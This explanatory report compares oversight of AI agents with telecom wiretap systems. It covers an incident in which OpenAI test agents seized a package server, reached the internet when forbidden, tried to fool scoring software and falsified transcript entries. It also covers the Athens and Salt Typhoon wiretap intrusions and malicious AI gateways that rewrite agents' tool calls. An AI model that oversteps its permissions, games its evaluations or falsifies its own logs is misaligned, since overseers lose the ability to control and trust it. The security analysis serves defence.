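Staff also had warnings that did not depend on reading transcripts. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual probing of the internal network. Responders traced it to one of the cyber tests, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. They repaired the server, and testing resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. A fuller record would have done little to change the June decision, since the responders already knew which test was responsible. OpenAI's new rule addresses such decisions. Responders are now expected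 to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

The record was much more useful afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

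Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning, so they could also investigate motive. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked in order to fool it. Hugging Face, working from outside, had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the company timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The disagreement is not fully settled, because OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to steal solutions.

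The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%, so that the transcript listed one command when a different one had run. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, and the copy of the message board did not include those exchanges. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

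The volume of transcripts was perhaps the greater difficulty. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, using about $400,000 of computing credits. These agents missed a large amount of data in one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

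As outsiders, they also depended on OpenAI, the company under investigation, to invite them in to see this central record. OpenAI chose the dates they examined, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from their report. They praise the company's openness and say they lost nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

OpenAI had put the package server between the agents and public sources of software, partly to limit the agents' access to the outside world. The agents used it as a message board, and some of them gained control of it. A gateway that every agent must use would be a similarly attractive target. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls, because "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

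### The telemetry paradox

Wijk and colleagues needed highly detailed records to explain what had happened, and such records are legally awkward for an ordinary company to keep. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, raised this problem when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing agents. ICLE calls it the "Telemetry Paradox", where telemetry means the data a system reports about its own operation. Securing agents requires detailed monitoring, but the monitoring collects sensitive data and creates a risk of surveillance, and companies often cannot tell in advance how much the law allows.

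If a hospital uses an agent to process insurance claims, its security staff need to see the agent's tool calls and reasoning to spot billing anomalies or instructions hidden in a document. But those records contain patients' medical details, which US health-privacy law requires the hospital to use as sparingly as possible. A software company whose agent works in many customers' systems needs to compare behaviour across customers to notice an intruder moving between them, but each customer's contract may set a different date for deleting the logs.

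US wiretap law adds to the doubt because it distinguishes between intercepting a message in transit and reading one from storage, and between a message's content and information about it. An agent's traffic is continuously copied and resent, and the arguments of a tool call could count as content under one provision and as system data under another. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to secure personal data and minimise how much they collect. The US Federal Trade Commission has penalised failures of both kinds. By ICLE's account, it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and ordered the alcohol-delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed.

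ICLE argues that companies respond to this doubt by monitoring too little, and supports the point with a standard model of security spending by Gordon and Loeb. In a simple version, a firm that would lose L in a breach chooses its spending z to make the total cost as small as possible:

p(z)L + z

Here p(z) is the probability of a breach, which falls as spending z rises, but by less with each additional dollar. The firm stops spending when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss, or −p′(z)L = 1. If every dollar of monitoring also brings c dollars of legal review and litigation risk, the firm stops earlier, when −p′(z)L = 1 + c. If c is 0.25, the last dollar of monitoring has to prevent $1.25 of expected loss to be worthwhile.

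The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is unknown. ICLE cites a result that the best level of security spending rarely exceeds 37% of certain expected losses, and infers that even modest legal ambiguity could eliminate much worthwhile monitoring. That does not follow from a ceiling on spending, because the effect depends on how quickly p(z) falls, which ICLE does not measure for agents. Its empirical evidence comes from other markets. For example, it cites a study which found that European privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store.

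ICLE would keep privacy limits on general interception, and it acknowledges that attackers can exploit monitoring components to extract private data, sometimes more successfully than they can from the model itself. It mainly asks NIST to define which telemetry security needs and to sort it by sensitivity. Records of which tool an agent called, login events and error codes would count as less sensitive than the content of the agent's work.

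The Hugging Face incident gives some support to handling activity signals separately from transcripts. OpenAI's alerts on June 27 and July 19 came from network probing and unusual account activity, and neither required anyone to read a transcript. Investigators needed the transcripts later, to explain what the agents were doing. A company could therefore monitor the less revealing signals all the time and restrict access to the content until there is something to investigate, but it would have to store the content from the start.

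### Watching the machine or the tool instead

A company can also monitor agents on the machines where they act. Software there can record which commands run and which files they touch, including activity that never crosses a model gateway, such as the download that follows an install command. The data can stay on each machine, so a thief who breaks into one machine gets only one agent's history, not the whole company's. OpenAI is adding such sensors to its research machines to detect agents that gain privileges they should not have. A sensor beyond the agents' reach might also have caught the falsified commands, because it would record what ran rather than what the transcript listed.

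If an agent takes over the machine, though, it can tamper with anything stored there. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint findings, that agents altered some activity logs within their reach. The investigators did not see them alter the source of the transcripts in the period they studied. This is a reason to send at least a copy of the record elsewhere, but doing so brings back some of the risk of a central store. Local monitoring also covers one machine at a time, so it would miss a pattern spread thinly across hundreds. In Europe, ICLE warns, reading information from a user's device may require consent unless it is strictly necessary, and regulators have not settled whether security monitoring qualifies.

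Companies that provide tools and online services can watch for misbehaviour at their own end without the cooperation of the agent's owner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company discovered the intrusion this way, by correlating its own security signals and using a language model to help separate real alerts from noise. It then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters, which are a form of central monitoring, blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

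A service observes only the part of an agent's work that reaches it. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it did not know which model was responsible. Its later timeline, as Schneier quotes it, covers about 17,600 actions, which the company reconstructed by matching its own logs with logs it had recovered from an outside machine the agents were using. A service with only its own logs would have had a much less complete account. Monitoring at the tool does not avoid the privacy problem either, because a tool's owner can often infer a user's purpose from the calls alone.

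The two companies made the connection on July 20, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. The companies only needed to compare a few stolen credentials, without access to all of each other's traffic. The exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose is meant to make such comparisons routine.

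## How wiretap systems have been hijacked

The package server that OpenAI's agents took over was partly there to contain them. People have hijacked wiretap systems too, and the best-documented case is from Greece. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping function of the country's largest mobile carrier, Vodafone Greece, to tap the phones of the prime minister and about 100 other people. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs how they did it from hundreds of pages of testimony to a parliamentary committee, technical documents and interviews.

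### Athens: a tapping function without its register

A mobile phone encrypts a call only as far as the nearest base station. The call then crosses the carrier's core network unencrypted until another base station encrypts it again for the receiving phone. A switching centre in the core network connects the call and handles it unencrypted, much as a gateway handles a prompt, so an intruder who controls the centre can listen without breaking any encryption.

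Vodafone's switching centres ran on the AXE, a line of computers made by the Swedish company Ericsson. A lawful wiretap on the AXE uses two pieces of software. The carrier's staff enter each court order in the interception management system (IMS), which passes the instruction to the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES). The RES runs in the exchange and copies the target's calls to a phone line that the police use.

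The IMS lists the taps that someone has requested, and the RES lists the taps that are running. If a number is in the RES but not in the IMS, somebody has probably started a tap without authority. An audit that compares the two lists will find any such number.

Vodafone had not bought the IMS, which Ericsson sold as an optional extra. But in early 2003 Vodafone's technicians upgraded the switches to a new release of the AXE software, which included the RES. From then on the switches could tap calls, although Vodafone had no normal way to order a tap and no list of authorised taps to check against. Its staff also had little reason to look at the RES, because Vodafone wasn't running any lawful taps on these switches.

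According to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), Vodafone didn't pay for the IMS because Greece had no law for such taps. The decree that set out the procedures took effect on March 10, 2005, two days after the company ordered its technicians to remove the intruders' software. Vodafone ordered the IMS from Ericsson that October.

### Rewriting a switch while it runs

The intruders sent the copied calls to 14 anonymous prepaid phones, which investigators later called shadow phones. They registered five in early June 2004 and nine more on August 4. Between August 4 and 10 they installed software in three of Vodafone's exchanges, and from August 9 to 11 they loaded the numbers they wanted to tap. The Olympic Games opened in Athens on August 13. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017) repeats a Greek minister's statement that the tapping began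 in June. August is the better date, because the first phones were registered in June but the software wasn't installed until August.

Carriers expect an AXE exchange to run for decades without stopping, because a restart would cut off calls and leave emergency services unreachable. Ericsson therefore lets technicians change the software while it is running. In 2004 the software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with a small spare area of memory for corrections. For example, to make the exchange do Z instead of Y when X is true, a technician writes Z into the block's spare area at a location L, then changes the original instruction from "if X, do Y" to "if X, go to L".

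The intruders used this ordinary maintenance technique to patch 29 blocks. Their patches started taps by calling the RES directly, without an IMS. Each tap then worked like a lawful one, except that the copy of the call went to a shadow phone, where someone could listen to it or record it. The exchange also texted the shadow phone the target's location and other details of the call.

The intruders seem to have put most of their effort into concealment. In a complete installation, the switch would have entered each tapped number in an official register. The intruders instead kept their numbers in two areas of their own software's memory, which did not appear in the switch's records. They also altered the command that lists active blocks to omit those related to interception.

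A routine check should still have exposed them. Before patching an exchange, technicians normally compare checksums, short codes computed from each block's contents, to confirm that nobody has changed the existing blocks. The blocks looked unaltered to Vodafone's staff. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had altered the command that prints the checksums, but they could not confirm it.

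The intruders also needed a way back in to update the list of targets from time to time. If someone with administrator status typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the exchange stopped recording commands in its transaction log, switched off the alarm that would have reported this, and accepted interception commands. The patches also added a new username and password. They were a rootkit, which is software that alters an operating system and hides the alteration. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier rootkit on a special-purpose machine such as a telephone switch.

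The targets included the prime minister's wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military and police officers, journalists, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, and nobody knows how many calls the intruders listened to or recorded, or what they learned from them.

### The undelivered text messages

The taps ran for nearly seven months and were discovered because the intruders made a mistake. In October 2004 they had installed their software in a fourth exchange, though they did not monitor anyone from it. On January 24, 2005, they made a software update that interfered with the forwarding of text messages from another carrier's customers. The undelivered messages triggered an automatic failure report. Vodafone thought the fault was unusual but fairly harmless and asked Ericsson to diagnose it.

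An AXE exchange regularly saves a dump, a complete copy of its programs and data, mainly so that engineers can recover from a failure. Ericsson's investigators examined these dumps first. They found two areas of memory full of phone numbers, and then the programs that used them. The programs were in machine code, so the investigators reconstructed an approximation of the source code, about 6,500 lines long, and ran it in a simulator to see what it did. Older dumps showed the period of the tapping and, for the tapped calls, who had called whom, when and for how long.

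The intruders had altered what the exchange reported to its operators, but had not altered the dumps, or not well enough. Engineers could examine the dumps without relying on the exchange's own commands. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend regular audits of this kind, provided the logs and dumps are kept where rogue software cannot change them, such as on a separate computer with its own software.

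Vodafone was still lucky to find the rogue code. On February 11, three weeks before Ericsson reported that the code existed, a routine upgrade destroyed it at one of the tapped exchanges. If Vodafone had upgraded every exchange before the faulty update, it might never have had a reason to look. Prevelakis and Spinellis think Vodafone already had the data to find the taps much earlier. Calls involving a tapped phone coincided with calls to a shadow phone, and a statistical analysis of the call records might have revealed the correlation. Phone companies already ran such analyses for marketing.

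### How the evidence disappeared

Ericsson told Vodafone about the rogue software on March 4, 2005. Technicians isolated it on March 7, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. Koronias later said the company had to react immediately. Leaving the software in place would have let strangers keep listening to the prime minister, but it would also have given the police a chance to locate the shadow phones by triangulation and catch the people who held them. The head of Greece's intelligence service told investigators that Vodafone's decision had tied its hands.

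Prevelakis and Spinellis think that removing the software almost certainly alerted the intruders. But in their timeline, the shadow phones made no calls after March 4, the day Ericsson reported its findings and three days before anyone at Vodafone touched the code. The timing may be a coincidence, or someone at one of the companies may have warned the intruders. If there was a warning, leaving the software in place would not have caught anyone.

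The other losses are harder to excuse. The exchanges' transaction logs might have recorded the installation of the rogue software, but Vodafone kept them for only five days to leave disk space for billing data, which it considered more important. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchange management system. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and contrary to company policy nobody had kept a backup. Vodafone also destroyed the visitors' books from one exchange when their six-month retention period ended. The books covered the period of the faulty update, and according to a state report the last person to enter the exchange before the messages failed had carried a visitor's badge.

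The authorities did not do much better. Vodafone had reported the matter to the prime minister's office and not to the police or to ADAE, the regulator for communications privacy. The police could have seized the equipment, but they mostly interviewed employees and collected what Vodafone gave them, apparently because they worried about disrupting the phone network. The government told the public in February 2006, eleven months after Vodafone's report.

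ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million that December. According to EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, the grounds included obstructing the investigation and failing to report the software. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* also lists failing to protect the network adequately, and gives the number of tapped customers as 106. Vodafone said it would challenge the decision in court.

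Prevelakis and Spinellis are uneasy about punishing the carrier. They argue that companies will hide break-ins if they expect to be made scapegoats, and that accusing Vodafone and Ericsson lost investigators the goodwill of the people who understood the system. This is a reasonable worry about future cases, but it does not account for the wiped access logs, which the carrier's own rules required it to back up.

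### Who tapped the Greek government

Nobody had identified the intruders when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007. Few people could program an AXE switch, but some of them were in Athens, where the Greek company Intracom Telecom had written much of the switch's software for Ericsson over 15 years. One of the four exchanges stood on Intracom's campus. Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote that help from inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of it. ADAE had gone further in 2006, calling the participation of Vodafone insiders "absolutely necessary" to certain phases, according to the Greek-Australian newspaper Neos Kosmos.

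Later evidence points to the US embassy. The 14 shadow phones had used four antennas in central Athens that cover the embassy. This is weak evidence on its own, since the antennas also cover much of the city centre. The purchase records are stronger evidence. Greek investigators traced four of the phones to a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens. Someone had taken the SIM card from one of the four and put it in a phone registered to the embassy, and the investigators traced more than 40 calls between that phone and embassy numbers. In February 2015, Greece issued an international arrest warrant for William Basil, a CIA officer who had worked at the embassy, on charges of espionage and eavesdropping. A prosecutor later proposed trying him, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. The charges remain accusations, and his relatives told The Intercept that they did not believe them.

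The Intercept also reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran the operation. Its main source is an unnamed former intelligence official. According to the official, the Greek government secretly agreed to let the NSA tap suspected terrorists during the Olympics, on the understanding that the agency would then switch off and remove the system. The NSA switched it off but left it in place, and later turned it back on without telling the Greeks, the ambassador or the CIA's own station chief in Athens.

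Classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, support parts of this. They describe the agency's largest ever deployment for an Olympics and say one of its units had broken into the networks of Greek communications providers. A 2012 presentation discusses how to exploit other countries' lawful-intercept systems, with Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest. But none of the passages The Intercept quotes describes taps on Greek ministers. The former official also says the Greeks traced the operation by triangulating signals, but Prevelakis and Spinellis say investigators never had the chance to do that. The embassy's link to the shadow phones is therefore fairly well supported, but the evidence for the NSA's role and the Greek government's consent depends much more on anonymous sources.

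If the former official is right, the Greek government let an ally use the wiretap function, outside Greek law and with no register of taps, and the ally then used it on the government. In the terms used for gateways, that would be capture by a party that exceeded its permission. The missing IMS would have mattered just as much as in a simple break-in, because Vodafone had no record that could have shown when the permitted taps ended and the others began.

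The case also involves a death that nobody has fully explained. On March 9, 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the software's removal, the family of Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, found him dead at home. He had accepted the software containing the RES from Ericsson on Vodafone's behalf. Some people suspect that he had helped the intruders, and others that he had discovered them, but neither has been established. A prosecutor closed the first inquiry in 2006 after finding no sign of a crime against him, but considered the death causally linked to the wiretapping. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had failed to investigate the death effectively. A third Greek investigation then deemed it a murder, according to The Press Project's *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder*.

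### Telecom Italia: the people who handled the requests

The Athens intruders would have had to get around the carrier's procedures if Vodafone had installed them. In Italy, prosecutors accused the person in charge of the procedures. Every authorised request from a magistrate for a wiretap on the network of Telecom Italia, the country's main phone company, passed through its chief of security, Giuliano Tavaroli. Prosecutors alleged that he had run an illegal surveillance programme, believed to have begun in 1996, with a senior officer of the military intelligence service SISMI and a private detective in Florence.

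The participants allegedly compiled files on politicians, magistrates, business people, football players and referees, as well as two reporters from the newspaper *La Repubblica* who were investigating the intelligence service. The motive seems to have been at least partly money, since participants reportedly shared about €20 million. It was never as clear who wanted the files or what they did with them.

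The scheme came to light in 2006 in two ways. Milan magistrates were already investigating the kidnapping of an Egyptian cleric, a case that involved SISMI. Adamo Bove, a security manager at Telecom Italia and a former police officer, had found a flaw that let people enter the company's system and set up taps without leaving a trace, and he reported it to the magistrates. Bove died that July in a fall from a motorway bridge. In September the police arrested Tavaroli and about twenty other people, including police officers and members of the secret services. They arrested the SISMI officer and the detective in December.

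It is uncertain how many people had their phones tapped in the affair. Accounts commonly say more than 5,000, but some give the same figure for people under illegal surveillance, which could include people whose files were compiled from call records, police databases and informants without anyone listening to their calls.

Despite that doubt, the affair exposes a weakness in safeguards such as CALEA's rule that a carrier's employee must take part in each interception on its premises. The rule depends on the employee being independent of whoever wants the tap. At Telecom Italia, the alleged organisers included both the person who handled lawful requests and an intelligence officer. Someone who handles lawful requests doesn't need to break in and knows which records an auditor would check. This may help explain why the scheme is thought to have lasted about ten years, and the Athens taps less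 than one.

### Salt Typhoon: the way in and the wiretap records

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the US government links to the Chinese state, though China denies involvement. In October 2024, press reports revealed that the group had broken into American phone and internet carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers might have had access for months or longer to the systems that carriers use to carry out court-authorised wiretaps, according to the reports, which Schneier discussed at the time. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine American carriers among the victims.

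The most reliable description of what the hackers took is a joint statement that the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on November 13, 2024. The agencies said the hackers stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied certain information that was subject to law-enforcement requests under court orders.

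That last item shows that the hackers obtained material connected with lawful surveillance. It doesn't show that they started taps of their own, as the intruders in Athens did, or that they used the wiretap function to reach the private communications. The statement lists those communications separately, and the hackers could perhaps have collected them from ordinary network equipment. Copied records alone are valuable. A foreign intelligence service that learns which phone numbers American investigators are tapping can work out which of its agents they have discovered, then warn those agents or feed them false information.

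The hackers seem to have entered by some ordinary route and come upon the wiretap systems later. Official and technical documents support this account over the one critics of CALEA often give, in which the hackers came in through the back door that the law forced carriers to build. In August 2025 the NSA, the FBI, CISA and agencies from a dozen other countries published an advisory on this group and others that overlap with it. They described hackers entering through known flaws that already had fixes, in routers and similar equipment, and said they had seen no use of previously unknown flaws. Once inside, the hackers changed router settings to keep their access, captured network traffic that carried administrators' credentials, and moved on to connected networks.

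Cisco, whose routers many of the carriers use, gave a similar account in February 2025. Its researchers found that in most of the break-ins they examined, the hackers had logged in with stolen credentials. In one case, the hackers kept their access for more than three years.

The hackers probably reached the wiretap systems after they were already in the carriers' networks. Nothing in these documents suggests that they got in through a wiretap system. However, the documents do not trace the full intrusion at each named carrier, from the first login to the copying of court-order material, so the sequence could have differed at one of the nine.

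The critics' argument still has force, because a wiretap system does more than give intruders another way in. Carriers that must be able to tap any customer also have to keep some record of which customers they are tapping, and an intruder who gets in by any route can look for that record. But the case doesn't support the stronger claim that the carriers would have been safe without CALEA. The hackers also took call records, which phone companies keep for their own purposes, and the flaws in the routers had nothing to do with wiretapping.

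The carriers do not seem to have been the first to notice the hackers. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, wrote in January 2025 that the agency's staff had detected them on federal networks before anyone connected them with the break-ins at the phone companies. In Athens, too, the first sign of trouble, the undelivered messages, came from outside the wiretap function.

### The FBI's surveillance network

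A wiretap leaves sensitive data with both the carrier and the agency that ordered it. In 2026, the US government opened an inquiry into abnormal activity on a network that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes a Justice Department notice to Congress that dates the start of the inquiry to February 17. The affected system contains data from electronic surveillance and information that identifies the people concerned.

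By April 2 the FBI had concluded that the breach was a "major incident". US agencies use this term for a breach likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, foreign relations or public confidence, and they must by law report such a breach to Congress within seven days. The finding is a formal judgement of severity and includes little information about what the intruders did. The FBI also opened a criminal investigation and moved to strengthen its security.

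The intruders reportedly came in through a vendor. If so, the security of the FBI's surveillance data depended on an outside company's systems, much as the security of Vodafone's switches depended partly on Ericsson and its contractors. Neither the route nor the intruders' identity has been confirmed. The inquiry began on February 17, but the intruders may have had access for some time before then. It is also unconfirmed which records they copied, if any, and whether they could have started or altered a tap from that network.

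## How AI gateways have been compromised

The people who broke into the FBI's surveillance network reportedly got in through a vendor. Attackers have also reached AI gateways through suppliers, by planting malicious code in software that companies then installed. In other cases, the gateway's operator was the attacker or had left the server open to anyone who found it.

The harm also depends on whether the attacker stole credentials or intercepted traffic. An attacker with a stolen credential can spend the victim's money or enter the victim's other systems until the victim revokes it. One who intercepts traffic can read prompts and responses, and perhaps alter them, for as long as they control the gateway. Accounts of these cases sometimes conflate the two, although the evidence for one is often much better than for the other.

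### Dishonest operators: a test of 428 gateways

*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) provides the main evidence about dishonest operators. Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 paid gateways from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops. They also collected 400 free gateways from public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how Liu and colleagues tested the gateways. They registered an account on each gateway and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can do little damage. They gave the agent randomly selected tasks that lead models to run commands, install packages and edit files. The agent carried out every tool call it received, while the sandbox monitored for connections to outside machines, changed files and unexpected programs. A separate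 AI agent then reviewed anything suspicious and classified it as harmless rewriting, possibly malicious or definitely malicious.

The researchers counted a gateway as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. They also planted bait to catch operators who only read the traffic. The bait included credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that alert their owner when anyone uses them, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet containing less than $50.

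| Behaviour | Paid gateways (of 28) | Free gateways (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to the emptying of the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

In the nine injections, someone clearly altered traffic. Using the planted credentials also required interception, because a thief could only have found them by reading the requests that contained them.

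Both of the gateways with triggers would have passed a short test. One began tampering only after 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent seemed to be approving every command automatically and the project was written in the programming language Rust or Go. Xie and colleagues point out that an auditor who runs a limited set of tests on such a gateway may see no tampering. At least nine gateways in the sample therefore tampered, and nobody knows how many others had triggers that the tests never met.

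The sample of paid gateways is too small for a reliable comparison with the free ones. One tampering gateway out of 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. No credential theft was found among the paid gateways, but if they were exactly as likely as the free ones to misuse a planted AWS credential, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

The sample also covers only part of the market. Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built from two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues did not test gateways that companies run for their own staff, invitation-only services, or well-known intermediaries such as OpenRouter. The figure of nine out of 428, about 2.1%, is a reasonable warning to someone choosing a free gateway from a public list, but it is not an estimate of the chance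 that an employer's gateway alters tool calls.

### Decoys that ended up carrying strangers' sessions

Outsiders can get at customers' traffic even if the gateway's operator is honest. Liu and colleagues showed this by offering bait to gateway operators.

Liu and colleagues began by leaking one of their OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that gateway operators use. People used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, including in more than seven Codex sessions. The traffic from at least one session contained several different credentials. The researchers could not always tell who had used the key. It might have been a gateway operator, an unrelated person who saw the leak, or someone further along a chain of resellers.

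The researchers then set up decoy gateways that were easy to break into. Some ran software with known flaws on 20 web domains, and others had weak passwords and ran at 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Later, people who had found the decoys began to route other users' agents through them.

The decoys processed about two billion tokens. They carried 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and 99 different credentials passed through in readable form. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking a person for approval. Liu and colleagues could have read everything in the sessions and changed the commands, though they say they kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

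This is the most direct evidence that strangers can gain control of a gateway without its users knowing. The users had presumably signed up with some reseller and could not see that their requests now passed through a researcher's decoy. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, agents ran every altered command, but they had mostly been set to approve actions automatically. The 91% figure shows that this setting was normal among the decoy's users too. These users may not be typical, because people who buy cheap access from resellers could be less cautious than a company's developers. The 440 sessions might also have come through only a few resellers, whose customers could share habits or setup instructions.

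### Chains of resellers

The decoys could collect this traffic because resellers often buy from other resellers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, which Crosley recounts, a developer buys access from a seller on Taobao. The seller buys it from an aggregator, which pools keys from many accounts and sends requests to OpenRouter, which passes them to the company that runs the model. Each of these four organisations decrypts the request, but the developer's agent is configured with only the first organisation's address. If one intermediary alters the response, the honest ones between it and the developer will pass on the altered version.

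To see how the risk could add up, suppose that each of the four had a 9 in 428 chance of tampering, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them tampers would be

1 − (1 − 9/428)⁴ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%, roughly four times the risk from one intermediary.

Neither assumption is safe. The rate comes from cheap and free gateways, and two of the four organisations in the example are an established intermediary and the company running the model, so applying the rate to them probably exaggerates the danger. But the rate may be too low for the cheap gateways, because it counts only the tampering that the tests triggered.

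The rate is also hard to interpret because the tests measured whole chains. When a gateway returned an altered tool call, Liu and colleagues could not tell whether that gateway or another one further upstream had altered it. If many of the 428 gateways were buying from resellers, 9 in 428 is closer to the risk for a complete chain than for a single gateway, and multiplying it counts some intermediaries more than once.

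Gateways are probably not independent, because they share software and suppliers. Fu and colleagues note that New API, one of the common templates, has been downloaded 1.25 million times. A flaw in it could let one attacker take over many gateways at once, and several resellers could buy from the same dishonest aggregator. This adds less uncertainty to the calculation than the rate itself does. If the rate were 9 in 428 for each intermediary, the chance that at least one of the four tampers would be between 2.1%, if all four always tamper together, and 8.4%, if no two ever tamper in the same chain. Shared software has more effect on the size of an incident, since a single compromise could expose the customers of hundreds of gateways on the same day.

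### The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

A company that runs its own gateway avoids resellers, but it still depends on whoever writes the software. LiteLLM, one of the most popular gateways, is open source and maintained by the company BerriAI. It gives access to more than 100 model providers through one interface. Programmers also build it into other software, and CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* puts its downloads at more than 97 million a month.

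The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source tool that BerriAI's automated build system used to scan code for security flaws. Hackers compromised Trivy in March 2026, and BerriAI believes they used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On March 24 they bypassed the company's release process and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install packages from. PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes after they went online at 10:39 UTC.

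LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malicious code in two releases of its gateway. In version 1.82.7, the code was in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python loads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody started the gateway. The malware searched the machine for passwords and keys, including cloud and database credentials, then encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address chosen to look like the company's own.

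Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were safe because the image specifies the exact version of each component and did not pick up the new releases. Anyone who installed LiteLLM during those minutes without a specified version, either directly or through another program, was at risk. Many of the infected machines were therefore probably developers' laptops and build servers that carried no one else's agent traffic.

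The LiteLLM attack was a theft of credentials, and there is little evidence that it went further. LiteLLM's account describes only a program that steals credentials, and doesn't mention the attackers reading any prompts or altering any responses. Liu and colleagues cite the attack as an example of large-scale tampering with tool calls. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* similarly describes the malicious code as having access to every request and response on affected systems. The attackers could have had that access on a machine that was running as a gateway.

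### What the August figures count

In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK reported that the attack had potentially affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that test and package software. According to CPO Magazine, the 153 GB of leaked data included model providers' keys and gateway configuration files.

CloudSEK warned that the totals describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers broke into every organisation or stole every credential. A more serious problem with the totals is that most of the exposure seems to have had little to do with LiteLLM. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security firm SOCRadar, examined the individual records and found that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions went online. The records begin five days before that release, on March 19,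 which matches the date of the Trivy compromise.

If SOCRadar is right, about 125 of the 2,500 organisations (5%) first appear in the data after the LiteLLM releases became available. Some of the others could have been exposed twice, so 125 isn't a count of everyone who installed the bad versions. But the 2,500 figure mainly measures exposure through a security scanner, so it shouldn't be used as evidence of how dangerous gateways are.

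Other counts use different units. Security Arsenal's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack (SANDCLOCK/TeamPCP)* (2026) repeats a finding by the firm Resecurity that the attack exposed credentials in 2,038 code repositories. That does not contradict CloudSEK, because one company may have hundreds of repositories. An API key is only a few dozen characters long, so the 153 GB figure is a very poor guide to how many usable keys the data contained.

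Reports conflict on what happened to the credentials afterwards. CloudSEK found no sign of them in criminal marketplaces, but CPO Magazine mentions newer information suggesting that people were already trading them, including on Telegram. Either way, the owners had reason to replace them. CloudSEK attributed the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members.

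### October: a malicious release with a genuine signature

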